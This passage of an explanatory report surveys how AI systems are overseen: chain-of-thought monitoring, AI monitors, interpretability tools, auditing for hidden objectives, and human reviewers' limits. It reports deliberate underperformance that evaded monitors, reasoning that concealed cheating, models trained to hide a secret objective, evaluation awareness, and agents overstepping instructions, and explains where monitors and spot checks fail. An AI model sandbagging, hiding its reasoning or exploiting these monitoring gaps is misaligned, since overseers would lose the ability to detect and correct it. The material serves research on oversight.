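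In a separate test, the automatic flags caught 80 per cent of the errors, but only 31 per cent of the flagged sentences contained an error. The tool narrows the search, but a person still has to judge each flag.

### Right answers with invalid working

A model can reach the right answer through an invalid step, and a reader who sees the right answer may assume that the working is right too. Puduppully and colleagues tested this assumption in September 2026 with artificial arithmetic problems in which a program can check every step. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 of another organ. To find the number of organs in a manatee, a model should add the glands to the other organs. If it adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands, it gets the same total, so the sum and the answer are correct even though the step is invalid.

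The researchers trained a small language model only on valid working, using problems with up to 15 operations, and then gave it harder ones. At 15 operations, 0.5 per cent of its correct answers came with invalid working. At 23 operations, the hardest level, the figure was 31.6 per cent, or 750 of 2,376. Nearly half of the 750 had faults that the program could detect without comparing them with the problem, mostly because it could not parse the text. The other 384 passed every check of form and arithmetic, so a person who checked only the arithmetic would have accepted them. They failed only when the program compared them with the problem, usually because a step had used the wrong quantity, as in the manatee example.

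They also trained models on damaged working. In one version, they scrambled roughly the first third of the text until it was unreadable. That model solved 75 per cent of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25 per cent for a model that wrote no working, so text that no person could follow still helped.

Puduppully and colleagues note that invalid text does not prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally. Their experiments did not measure whether the text was faithful or how well a safety monitor would have done with it, and they consider it unwarranted to extrapolate directly from such small models to the most advanced ones. They warn that text that is reliable on familiar problems may be less reliable on harder ones. This matters for oversight because an overseer is least able to check the answer to a hard problem independently, and so has the most reason to rely on the model's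 written reasoning.

### AI monitors and the people behind them

A widely used model writes far more than people could read, so developers have other AI models do most of the reading. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that examines the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. Inside the company, the monitor alerts people who can stop the work. Their position is much like that of Waymo's remote agents. They can be skilled and have full authority, but they may never hear about a case that the monitor misses.

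Such monitors are hard to test on real misconduct because models seldom misbehave on demand. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary physics mistakes instead. Three advanced models wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 difficult questions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Eight AI monitors then judged whether each solution contained an error.

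The researchers scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed. Guessing scores 0.5. The monitors averaged 0.637 when they did not know the correct answer and 0.796 when they did. Knowing the answer helped them catch more errors only in solutions with a wrong final answer, which they flagged 30 percentage points more often. They flagged the 24 solutions with a right answer but faulty reasoning 8 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance. A rule that flagged every wrong answer without reading the reasoning would have scored 0.888.

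In a further test, seven of the monitors read the same solutions with false information about the answer. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the correct one, the monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer faulty solutions than when they had the true answer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was the best of the eight at judging solutions without an answer, but the share of faulty solutions it flagged fell from 83 per cent with no answer to 19 per cent with the false one. When the researchers gave a wrong answer alongside a sound solution, flags rose by 58 percentage points. In 83 per cent of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, where there was no error.

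It is reasonable to give weight to an answer from a reliable source, but monitoring a model's reasoning is most valuable when the answer looks fine and the way the model reached it was flawed. The evidence on such cases is thin. It comes from 24 solutions, and the error undermined the main argument in only two of them. None of the models was trying to hide anything.

The physicists in this study did several jobs that the monitors could not. They and their colleagues decided what counts as an error, and whether that includes a false start that the model later abandons. They found that 16 of 99 published reference answers were wrong or physically defective. They also annotated 174 of the solutions. Two AI models debated all 237, and the lead author settled the disagreements.

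Expert readers were not always reliable. In a pilot, pairs of annotators agreed 86 per cent of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43 per cent on which step was the first to go wrong. A skilled person can still reduce the risk from a monitor's weakness by reading a sample of the cases the monitor passed, and by judging the argument in each before looking at the answer.

### From the 2025 position paper to GPT-6 Astra

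In July 2025, 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published *Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety*. Korbak, Balesni and their co-authors argued that developers should use written reasoning as one imperfect layer of oversight and track whether it stayed monitorable. They called the opportunity fragile because changes in training could make the text less informative and future models might reason in internal numbers instead of words.

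Fourteen months later, OpenAI reported that its new model GPT-6 Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In OpenAI's tests, a second model reads the chain of thought and answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answer to a medical question. The score is the share of cases with the behaviour that this monitor catches, multiplied by the share of cases without it that the monitor clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. One that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72.

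Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most text lengths, mainly because it wrote less and more often left its reasoning empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote at length, the gap mostly closed, though not in every test. Sometimes a patient's opinion affected Astra's answer, but its chain of thought gave a seemingly unrelated reason. Its final answers, however, acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. Monitors that saw only actions and answers scored higher with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that saw everything generally scored lower.

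OpenAI also found that Astra can complete many more tasks without any written reasoning. This weakens the main reason for reading the text, which is that a model has to write out difficult reasoning. Astra also has much more control over what it writes. OpenAI asked models to obey arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among texts of similar length, Astra obeyed 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one case, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly, so its written reasoning contained nothing about how it had found the answer.

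When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded, for instance by deliberately doing badly in a test without the monitors noticing. The company found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text, which suggests that the danger is mostly limited to tasks the model can do without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. It also concludes that developers need auditing methods beyond the chain of thought, and reading a model's internal activity is one candidate.

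OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. Its system card includes a reason to treat that evidence cautiously. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being under evaluation in 41 per cent of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it observed as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

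The cause of the change is still unclear. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the content of the reasoning. Astra's control over its text increased during reinforcement learning, along with its ability to work without any text.

Other companies have reported smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than the company's past models, though it found Argon's reasoning "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". Argon had no more control over its text than an earlier Gemini model after the company adjusted for length. Anthropic reported a slight increase in control for Claude Mythos 5.1.

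These results are difficult to compare because each company uses its own tests. Davies and Bearman propose five things that developers should disclose, including whether qualified outsiders can read the raw reasoning. No company reports all five, but each of the five is reported by at least one company. Developers have legitimate reasons to restrict access to the raw reasoning, since competitors could train models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information. But outside experts must then judge a model's reasoning from whatever its developer chooses to show.

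### How training can remove the evidence

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that when training penalises reasoning that a monitor flags, a model can learn to write reasoning that evades the monitor. Davies and Bearman explain that such a penalty puts pressure on a model to hide its bad intentions rather than change its behaviour. A developer who penalised cheating in the reasoning, and measured progress by how much cheating still appeared there, would then overestimate how much the penalty had achieved.

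A model's written reasoning may become a poor guide to its behaviour even when training never scores that reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open models with rewards that contradicted the models' instructions, and never scored the reasoning. In one task, the instructions set a word limit, but the reward went to answers that exceeded it. The models learned to exceed the limit, sometimes by a factor of three, while their reasoning was still mainly about staying within it. Across three tasks, an AI monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18 per cent of the runs in which a model had cheated.

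The monitor did not see the answers. A person could have caught the overlong ones by counting words, so in this task the output showed a problem that the written reasoning did not. The coding task is closer to the cases that worry overseers, because the faulty programs passed some tests and failed others, so a quick trial might not have exposed them.

Yan and Hewitt also tried a remedy. They had a language model examine a sample of outputs and rewards and describe what the reward seemed to favour, then included this description in the instructions during training. The trained models mentioned the real aim in their reasoning much more often, and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. Nobody has to know beforehand what is wrong with the reward, but the method depends on the other model describing the reward well.

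### Useful evidence and poor explanation

Researchers who want to preserve written reasoning have evidence that it helps with monitoring. In OpenAI's standard tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026, OpenAI's monitor of written reasoning was not running. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has said the monitor would probably have caught them. Written reasoning can also help distinguish a deliberate failure from an honest mistake when the actions look the same.

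Critics reply that none of this makes the text an explanation. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use chains of thought only to improve a model's performance, and should produce explanations for users separately. Levy and colleagues would still study the text, but would not take it at face value.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. An explanation has to identify what caused the answer, but text can be evidence of misconduct if it merely appears more often when a model misbehaves than when it doesn't. Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of its runs, and that suspicious text appears in 60 per cent of those runs and 1 per cent of the rest. By Bayes' rule, finding suspicious text raises the probability of misconduct from 1 per cent to about 38 per cent, which is ample reason to investigate. Finding none lowers it only to about 0.4 per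 cent.

Now suppose that suspicious text appears in only 18 per cent of bad runs, the rate at which Yan and Hewitt's monitor flagged cheating. Finding such text still raises the probability that a run is bad to about 15 per cent, but not finding it lowers the probability only to 0.8 per cent, so a clean chain of thought provides almost no reassurance. As models learn to write down less of their reasoning, overseers can still act on suspicious text when they find it, but its absence should reassure them less and less.

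Google DeepMind is preparing for the possibility that even this evidence disappears. Its *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says the company expects it would then rely on AI control, meaning safeguards designed to limit the damage even if a model is working against its overseers.

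## Reading the system's internal activity

A model that writes down less of its reasoning still computes its answers internally. For each word or word fragment in a text, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which it passes to later layers. A developer can record all these numbers, but they come without labels. Interpretability is the attempt to use this internal activity to work out what a network represents and computes.

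### From activations to a claim

Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". It might first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it might have memorised a similar sentence, and the answer would be the same. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for the difference inside the model:

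1. They found recurring features. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes its activity hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a second network to reproduce the neurons' output with 30 million replacement units, of which only a few are active at once. These units, called features, often correspond to a single concept.
2. They labelled features by reading passages of text that activate each one. A feature that responds to passages about Texas became a "Texas" feature.
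3. They traced how the features influence one another. A program estimated how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the answer, and removed the weak links. The result is called an attribution graph, and the method is called circuit tracing.
4. They grouped features with related meanings and similar roles. In the simplified graph, "Dallas" led to "Texas", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together led to "say Austin".
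5. They changed the features in the original model and watched what happened. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features, left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and made the model name other states' capitals. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, which they had found using a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

The first four steps describe the second network, which the companion methods paper, *Circuit Tracing*, calls a replacement model. This network only approximates Claude, so the graph is a hypothesis until the fifth step tests it. Even then, the way the researchers hold features at their new values guarantees some of the agreement with the graph, so they give most weight to changes in what Claude writes.

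The researchers concluded that Claude does reason in two steps here, but the graph also contained a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", a shortcut the model was using at the same time.

### Where the researcher's judgement comes in

The Dallas prompt suits this method because the two explanations predict different graphs. A person had to think of the prompt and then decide which parts of the graph mattered, since much of any graph is uninformative. When the model does a sum, for example, many features indicate only that the text contains numbers.

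Labels also depend on context. One of the Texas features responds to text about the state's law and government. The researchers judged the legal part of its meaning irrelevant to the question about Dallas, although it could matter in another prompt. They call their simplified diagrams subjective, but they fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effects of the changes, so they could not adjust the labels or groups to fit the results.

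The team also found that Claude can plan a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Changing the planned word's features at other positions had no effect on the rhyme. Because a language model writes one word at a time, the researchers had expected Claude to improvise, choosing a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line. The finished couplet is consistent with that plausible but incorrect explanation.

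The team found such planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. Claude may not always plan ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked features for the planned words.

### Hours of work for a short prompt

In March 2025 Anthropic said that understanding a model's circuits took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. Reasoning models can write thousands of words on a single problem. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that a trained person could usually see the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments, but their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If the failures took as long as the successes, each insight took four to eight hours of a trained person's time.

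Anthropic then released a version of the method for models whose weights, or connection strengths, anyone can download. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* also announced a website for exploring the graphs. Other researchers began automating the labelling and grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a way to group features with less human labour. In *ADAG* (2026), one language model proposes labels and another scores them.

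The simplest approach may be to have a language model do the whole task, as Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) did in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. Their program gives the language model five passages that activate each feature, prompts it to describe the feature, and then has it sort the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

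Patel and colleagues compared the program's groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. Another language model read a description of each group and tried to pick out the passages that belonged to it. It was right about 82 per cent of the time for the human groups and 83 per cent for the program's. This shows that the groups were coherent, but a coherent group can still be the wrong one to explain an answer.

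A better test used 100 questions like the one about Dallas. The program found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 of them, and suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely. But the researchers already knew what the intermediate step should be, and the model was small. On arithmetic, the program's labels were too coarse to capture structure that people had already found.

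They also searched without a set question. The program labelled graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, a language model chose ten as the most interesting, and people found two of those worth reporting. In one, the model being studied was completing a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Nobody knows how many interesting graphs were among the 990 that the language model rejected.

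A person may not need to look at the graph. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues (2026) gave ordinary AI agents tools for reading attribution graphs and had them answer questions in plain language. On three tasks, the agents matched or outperformed specialised methods that did not use the graphs.

Some researchers doubt that such detailed reconstruction is the best use of their time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explains why his team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to simpler work that it can test on current models. He points to a case at Anthropic where steering (adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations) worked better than complex methods.

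### The search for a hidden objective

Tracing one answer is easier than finding out whether a model has a goal that nobody has thought to ask about. To test whether auditors could detect such a goal, researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a secret objective.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) explains that the training relied on an invented academic paper. The invented paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The trainers first taught the model from documents about this paper, then trained it to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. An auditor who noticed the chocolate in its recipes had found only a symptom, and to win had to discover that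 the model was exploiting what it had learned about reward models.

Anthropic set this challenge for teams of human researchers in 2025. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that access to the training data was crucial to success in the early attempts. This is unsurprising, since the data contained the documents describing the biases.

Lindsey and colleagues, who knew about the objective, used circuit tracing to study the same kind of model. They found a feature for reward-model biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one when they presented the same text without the conversation format. Suppressing this and related features made the model much less likely to add an unrequested rhyme after a poem. Its tendency to add chocolate depended mostly on other routes through the network, so even a correct account of the objective did not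 fully explain one of its best-known effects.

A human team cannot repeat the challenge once it knows the answer, and expert auditors are too few to compare many tools, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent with interpretability tools and access to training data found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The researchers had used the challenge while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

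Another of Anthropic's agents, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour, found seven of ten implanted behaviours. It also produced many transcripts that a person had to review.

Anthropic later built AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with hidden behaviours, to compare auditing tools. In this comparison, an AI auditor did best with tools that only prompted the model, especially those that used other language models to write varied prompts. Tools for reading internal activity could help, but an auditor should probably start by asking the model many different questions.

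### Descriptions in words

Researchers can train a language model to describe activations directly instead of interpreting features one by one. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert one model's activations into a second model's input along with a question. For example, they might insert activations from a film review and ask whether it is positive. The second model, called the oracle, learns from about a million examples with known answers.

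Oracles were tested on models trained to keep secrets. Some gave hints about a secret word but never stated it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method of reading internal activity. For models that followed a hidden instruction, it was right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. On one of the three kinds of secret, a method that used only the model's answers did better than the oracle.

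An oracle is a reporter, like the one that answers questions about the diamond in the vault, and can fail in similar ways. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that develop blind spots for particular concepts after further training. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites a study of safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check. A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model has taken the user for a Russian speaker, the oracle may answer yes because that sounds plausible.

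#### Checking a description by working backwards

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, need neither a question nor labelled answers. One language model receives an activation and writes a description of it. A second model receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as follows:

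Variance explained = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 0 is the score for always guessing the average activation and 1 is a perfect score.

A good score does not prove that the description is true, because its wording could carry a hidden code, as it could in a chain of thought. But the scores fell only slightly when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French.

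Many details were nevertheless false. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean history, a description might name a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text the model had read, because they had no comparable record of its reasoning to check against.

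An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the answer began, which suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for independent evidence in the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English with their answers left in the original language.

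In another case, researchers had a calculation tool return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

The researchers also tested the effect of editing a description. In the description for the carrot couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", reconstructed the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half of the time, and some of the other attempts produced odd text. The description had therefore captured something the model used, but imperfectly.

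#### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave the method to an AI auditor investigating the model with the hidden objective. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). With other tools, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent.

The auditor had some help, because the researchers read activations from the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already found the reward-model feature. When they used a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

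More access did not always help. Auditors that could search only the early training documents often found the invented paper almost at once. Auditors that could search all the training data did worse because they looked mainly at the later stages, where they expected the problem to be.

Auditing that succeeds 15 per cent of the time is useful for finding problems, but an audit that finds none gives little reassurance, because problems may still be present. The same is true of a chain of thought that shows no problems.

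### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

A description in words can convey only what its reader has concepts for. Researchers have used chess to test whether experts can learn new concepts from a stronger system. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for concepts that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters.

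They represented a concept as a direction *v* in the network's internal space. AlphaZero compares many possible sequences of moves before it plays. Let *z*⁺ be the activations for a position in the sequence it prefers, and *z*⁻ those for the corresponding position in a weaker one. The researchers looked for the *v* with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfied

*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

for every such pair. This means that the concept is at least as strongly present in the better plan as in the worse one. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. Keeping the sum small sets most of the entries in *v* to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

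They then discarded concepts that did not distinguish AlphaZero's games from human ones, and concepts whose examples did not help another AI program learn. For each remaining concept, they found positions that illustrated it. In one, most players would attack the weakened enemy king with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, which is slower but the only way to keep its advantage.

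The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles without help. Next they studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives their scores, where a correct answer means AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
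| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, by between 6 and 42 percentage points. But each attempted only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage. Their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the smallest individual gain was a single puzzle. The new puzzles may also have been easier. No comparison group studied unrelated solutions, so the study can't show whether the players learned the particular concepts or just came to expect unusual moves.

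The players' comments suggest that they learned something. One grandmaster missed AlphaZero's plan in all four puzzles for one concept, then found it in two of four new ones. After seeing the analysis, the same player had also recognised why an unfamiliar bishop move was clever. Others mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final test but rejected it, perhaps because they still trusted their usual principles. One concept, which involved valuing space over material, did not seem to transfer at all.

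Experts can apparently learn to see some of the patterns that a stronger system detects, even when nobody can put them neatly into words. But the conditions here were favourable, because all the evidence was on the board, the pupils were among the best players in the world, and the researchers had selected concepts that could be taught, at least to another program. A radiologist has no comparable way to practise seeing the diffuse cue for race in an X-ray.

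The test also rewarded players for agreeing with AlphaZero. An overseer has to recognise when the system is wrong, and the study did not test that.

### Who can check an automated reader

Labelling and grouping features took an expert hours in March 2025, but a program can now do it for cents, at least for a small model. More work remains for experts in choosing what to investigate and testing whether the result is true. Natural language autoencoders write hundreds of words about each activation. For transcripts longer than about ten thousand words and word fragments, reading all of this output is impractical, so someone has to choose which parts of the transcript to examine.

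A person can check an automated reader without being able to read activations herself. She can test it on a model whose secret she already knows, or change the activations it describes and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted. If the reader attributes a problem to the training data, she can search for the faulty examples. These checks are better at exposing false claims than omissions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, may be impossible for a model to put into words.

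Using one AI model to check another helps only if they do not make the same mistakes. In the audit with natural language autoencoders, the target, the reader, the auditor and the grader were all versions of Claude. Two of the researchers graded 22 of the auditor's reports by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its judgements matched theirs. The grader then scored the remaining reports, so the published success rates depend on this small amount of human reading.

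Outside experts can repeat much of this work on models with downloadable weights, for which Anthropic has released trained autoencoders. Anthropic does not release the weights of its own commercial models, so experts who want to study those need the company to give them access to the activations or run the tests for them.

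## Limits of attention, time and skill

Even an expert with full access to a system's internal activity can examine only a little of it in a day. Overseers in ordinary workplaces usually have minutes or seconds for each decision and must stay alert through long periods when nothing is wrong.

### How many reviewers a system needs

If people review every request, staffing follows from a simple formula:

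Reviewers needed = requests per hour × hours per review

If a company has 200 AI agents that each request approval six times an hour, it must review 1,200 requests an hour. If a proper review takes two minutes, those requests take 40 hours to review, so the company needs 40 reviewers, one for every five agents. Waymo can manage with one person for about 43 cars only if its cars request help less often than these agents or its staff respond faster than these reviewers.

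Those 40 reviewers could never take a break, and a backlog that built up when many agents sent requests at once would never clear. With 50 reviewers, each would be busy 80 per cent of the time, so the team could clear a backlog.

If the company hires only five people, they have 15 seconds per request. That may be enough to recognise an obviously destructive command, but not to find out whether the database it would delete is a spare copy or the live one. They could instead spend two minutes on one request in eight and let the rest through.

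### What spot checks catch

Let *s* be the share of actions that reviewers sample at random, and *d* the chance that a reviewer who looks at a bad action recognises it. The chance of catching any particular bad action is *sd*, so the chance of missing all of *k* bad actions is (1 − *sd*)^*k*. Therefore:

Chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − *sd*)^*k*

With *s* = 0.1 and *d* = 0.5, reviewers have a 5 per cent chance of catching a single bad action and about a 64 per cent chance of catching at least one of twenty. On average, the first bad action they catch will be the twentieth. Spot checks are therefore much better at revealing a recurring fault than at stopping a single disaster.

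The formula assumes that missing one bad action does not make missing the next more likely. In practice, a reviewer who fails to recognise one disguised payment will probably miss others like it. If reviewers always recognise half of all kinds of bad action and never recognise the other half, *d* is still 0.5 on average. But if all twenty bad actions are of the same kind, the chance of catching at least one falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.9^20), or about 44 per cent, and checking every action would raise it only to 50 per cent.

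The five overworked reviewers can also use the product *sd* to decide how to spend their time. If a two-minute review catches half of bad actions, carefully reading one request in eight catches 6.25 per cent of them (*sd* = 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625). Glancing at every request for 15 seconds is better only if it catches more than that. Reviewers could improve on both options by concentrating on deletions, payments and other actions that are hard to undo.

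### Approval fatigue

A reviewer's chance of recognising a bad action changes over the day. People watching for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, which psychologists call vigilance decline. Approval fatigue is a similar effect, caused by repeatedly answering the same kind of question when the answer is nearly always yes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

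The same post reports that users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, close to the company's later figure of 97 per cent. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97 per cent if three requests in a hundred deserved refusal, so judging whether users were careful or inattentive requires knowing which requests they should have refused.

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a clearly dangerous command. It paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with such a command. Approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

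This is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, but the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Those who had already answered 50 requests may also have differed from the others in ways besides tiredness. And Anthropic published the result to support its own product, auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks actions in place of the user.

#### Asking less often

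Frequent requests for approval can lead people to switch the checks off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Users were much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude presented for approval. Some of these rejections probably reflected taste rather than errors, but they show that people don't approve everything by reflex. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that an agent should complete a logical unit of work and then present all the changes for review together. A person can then judge related actions as a whole, as long as none does lasting damage before the review.

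Auto mode reduces the number of requests by having the classifier decide most cases. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 89 per cent, including all but six of those that the testers refused. Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943, so the human check would have added less than one percentage point.

People may add more when the danger is less obvious. Anthropic also tried the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and it missed 17 per cent. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it, an error the user could recognise because she knew what she had meant. In one example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

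The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. So people do catch some dangerous actions, but nobody knows how many they missed. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode.

If a similar filter referred one request in a hundred to a person, the company with 200 agents would have 12 referrals an hour, and a single reviewer could spend five minutes on each. However, that reviewer would never see a dangerous action that the filter had passed, so the company would still need to spot-check the other 99 per cent.

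#### Planting errors on purpose

An employer can estimate *d*, the reviewers' chance of recognising a bad action, by regularly planting errors. Mitchell and colleagues propose that missing one should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But one miss is weak evidence. A reviewer who catches five of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate between about 19 and 81 per cent. If the reviewer catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40 to 60 per cent, so an employer would learn more by combining results across a team.

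The planted errors also have to be as hard to recognise as real ones, or the estimate will be too high. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output when it is wrong, can affect even people who are fresh and have only a few cases to judge. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

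| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns includes both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, so it overstates the harm. Experience made little difference when the advice was right but a large difference when it was wrong. A hospital that measured its radiologists only on cases where the system was right would therefore hardly notice the value of its most experienced staff.

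### Forty heart sounds

A system can also get worse while people are using it. In a trial published in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues examined whether doctors would notice. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were doctors still in training, and 11 were experienced doctors.

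Each participant classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Participants were told that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had edited its answers. The answers were correct for 90 per cent of the first ten recordings, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the sound and the picture of the sound also came from different recordings, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

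Participants' accuracy with the system fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants overruled the system more often than not, but the bad advice still lowered their accuracy. Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the system's, and these unaided answers did not become less accurate. From the second block on, participants did better with the system than it would have done alone, but worse than people did without it.

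#### Who noticed

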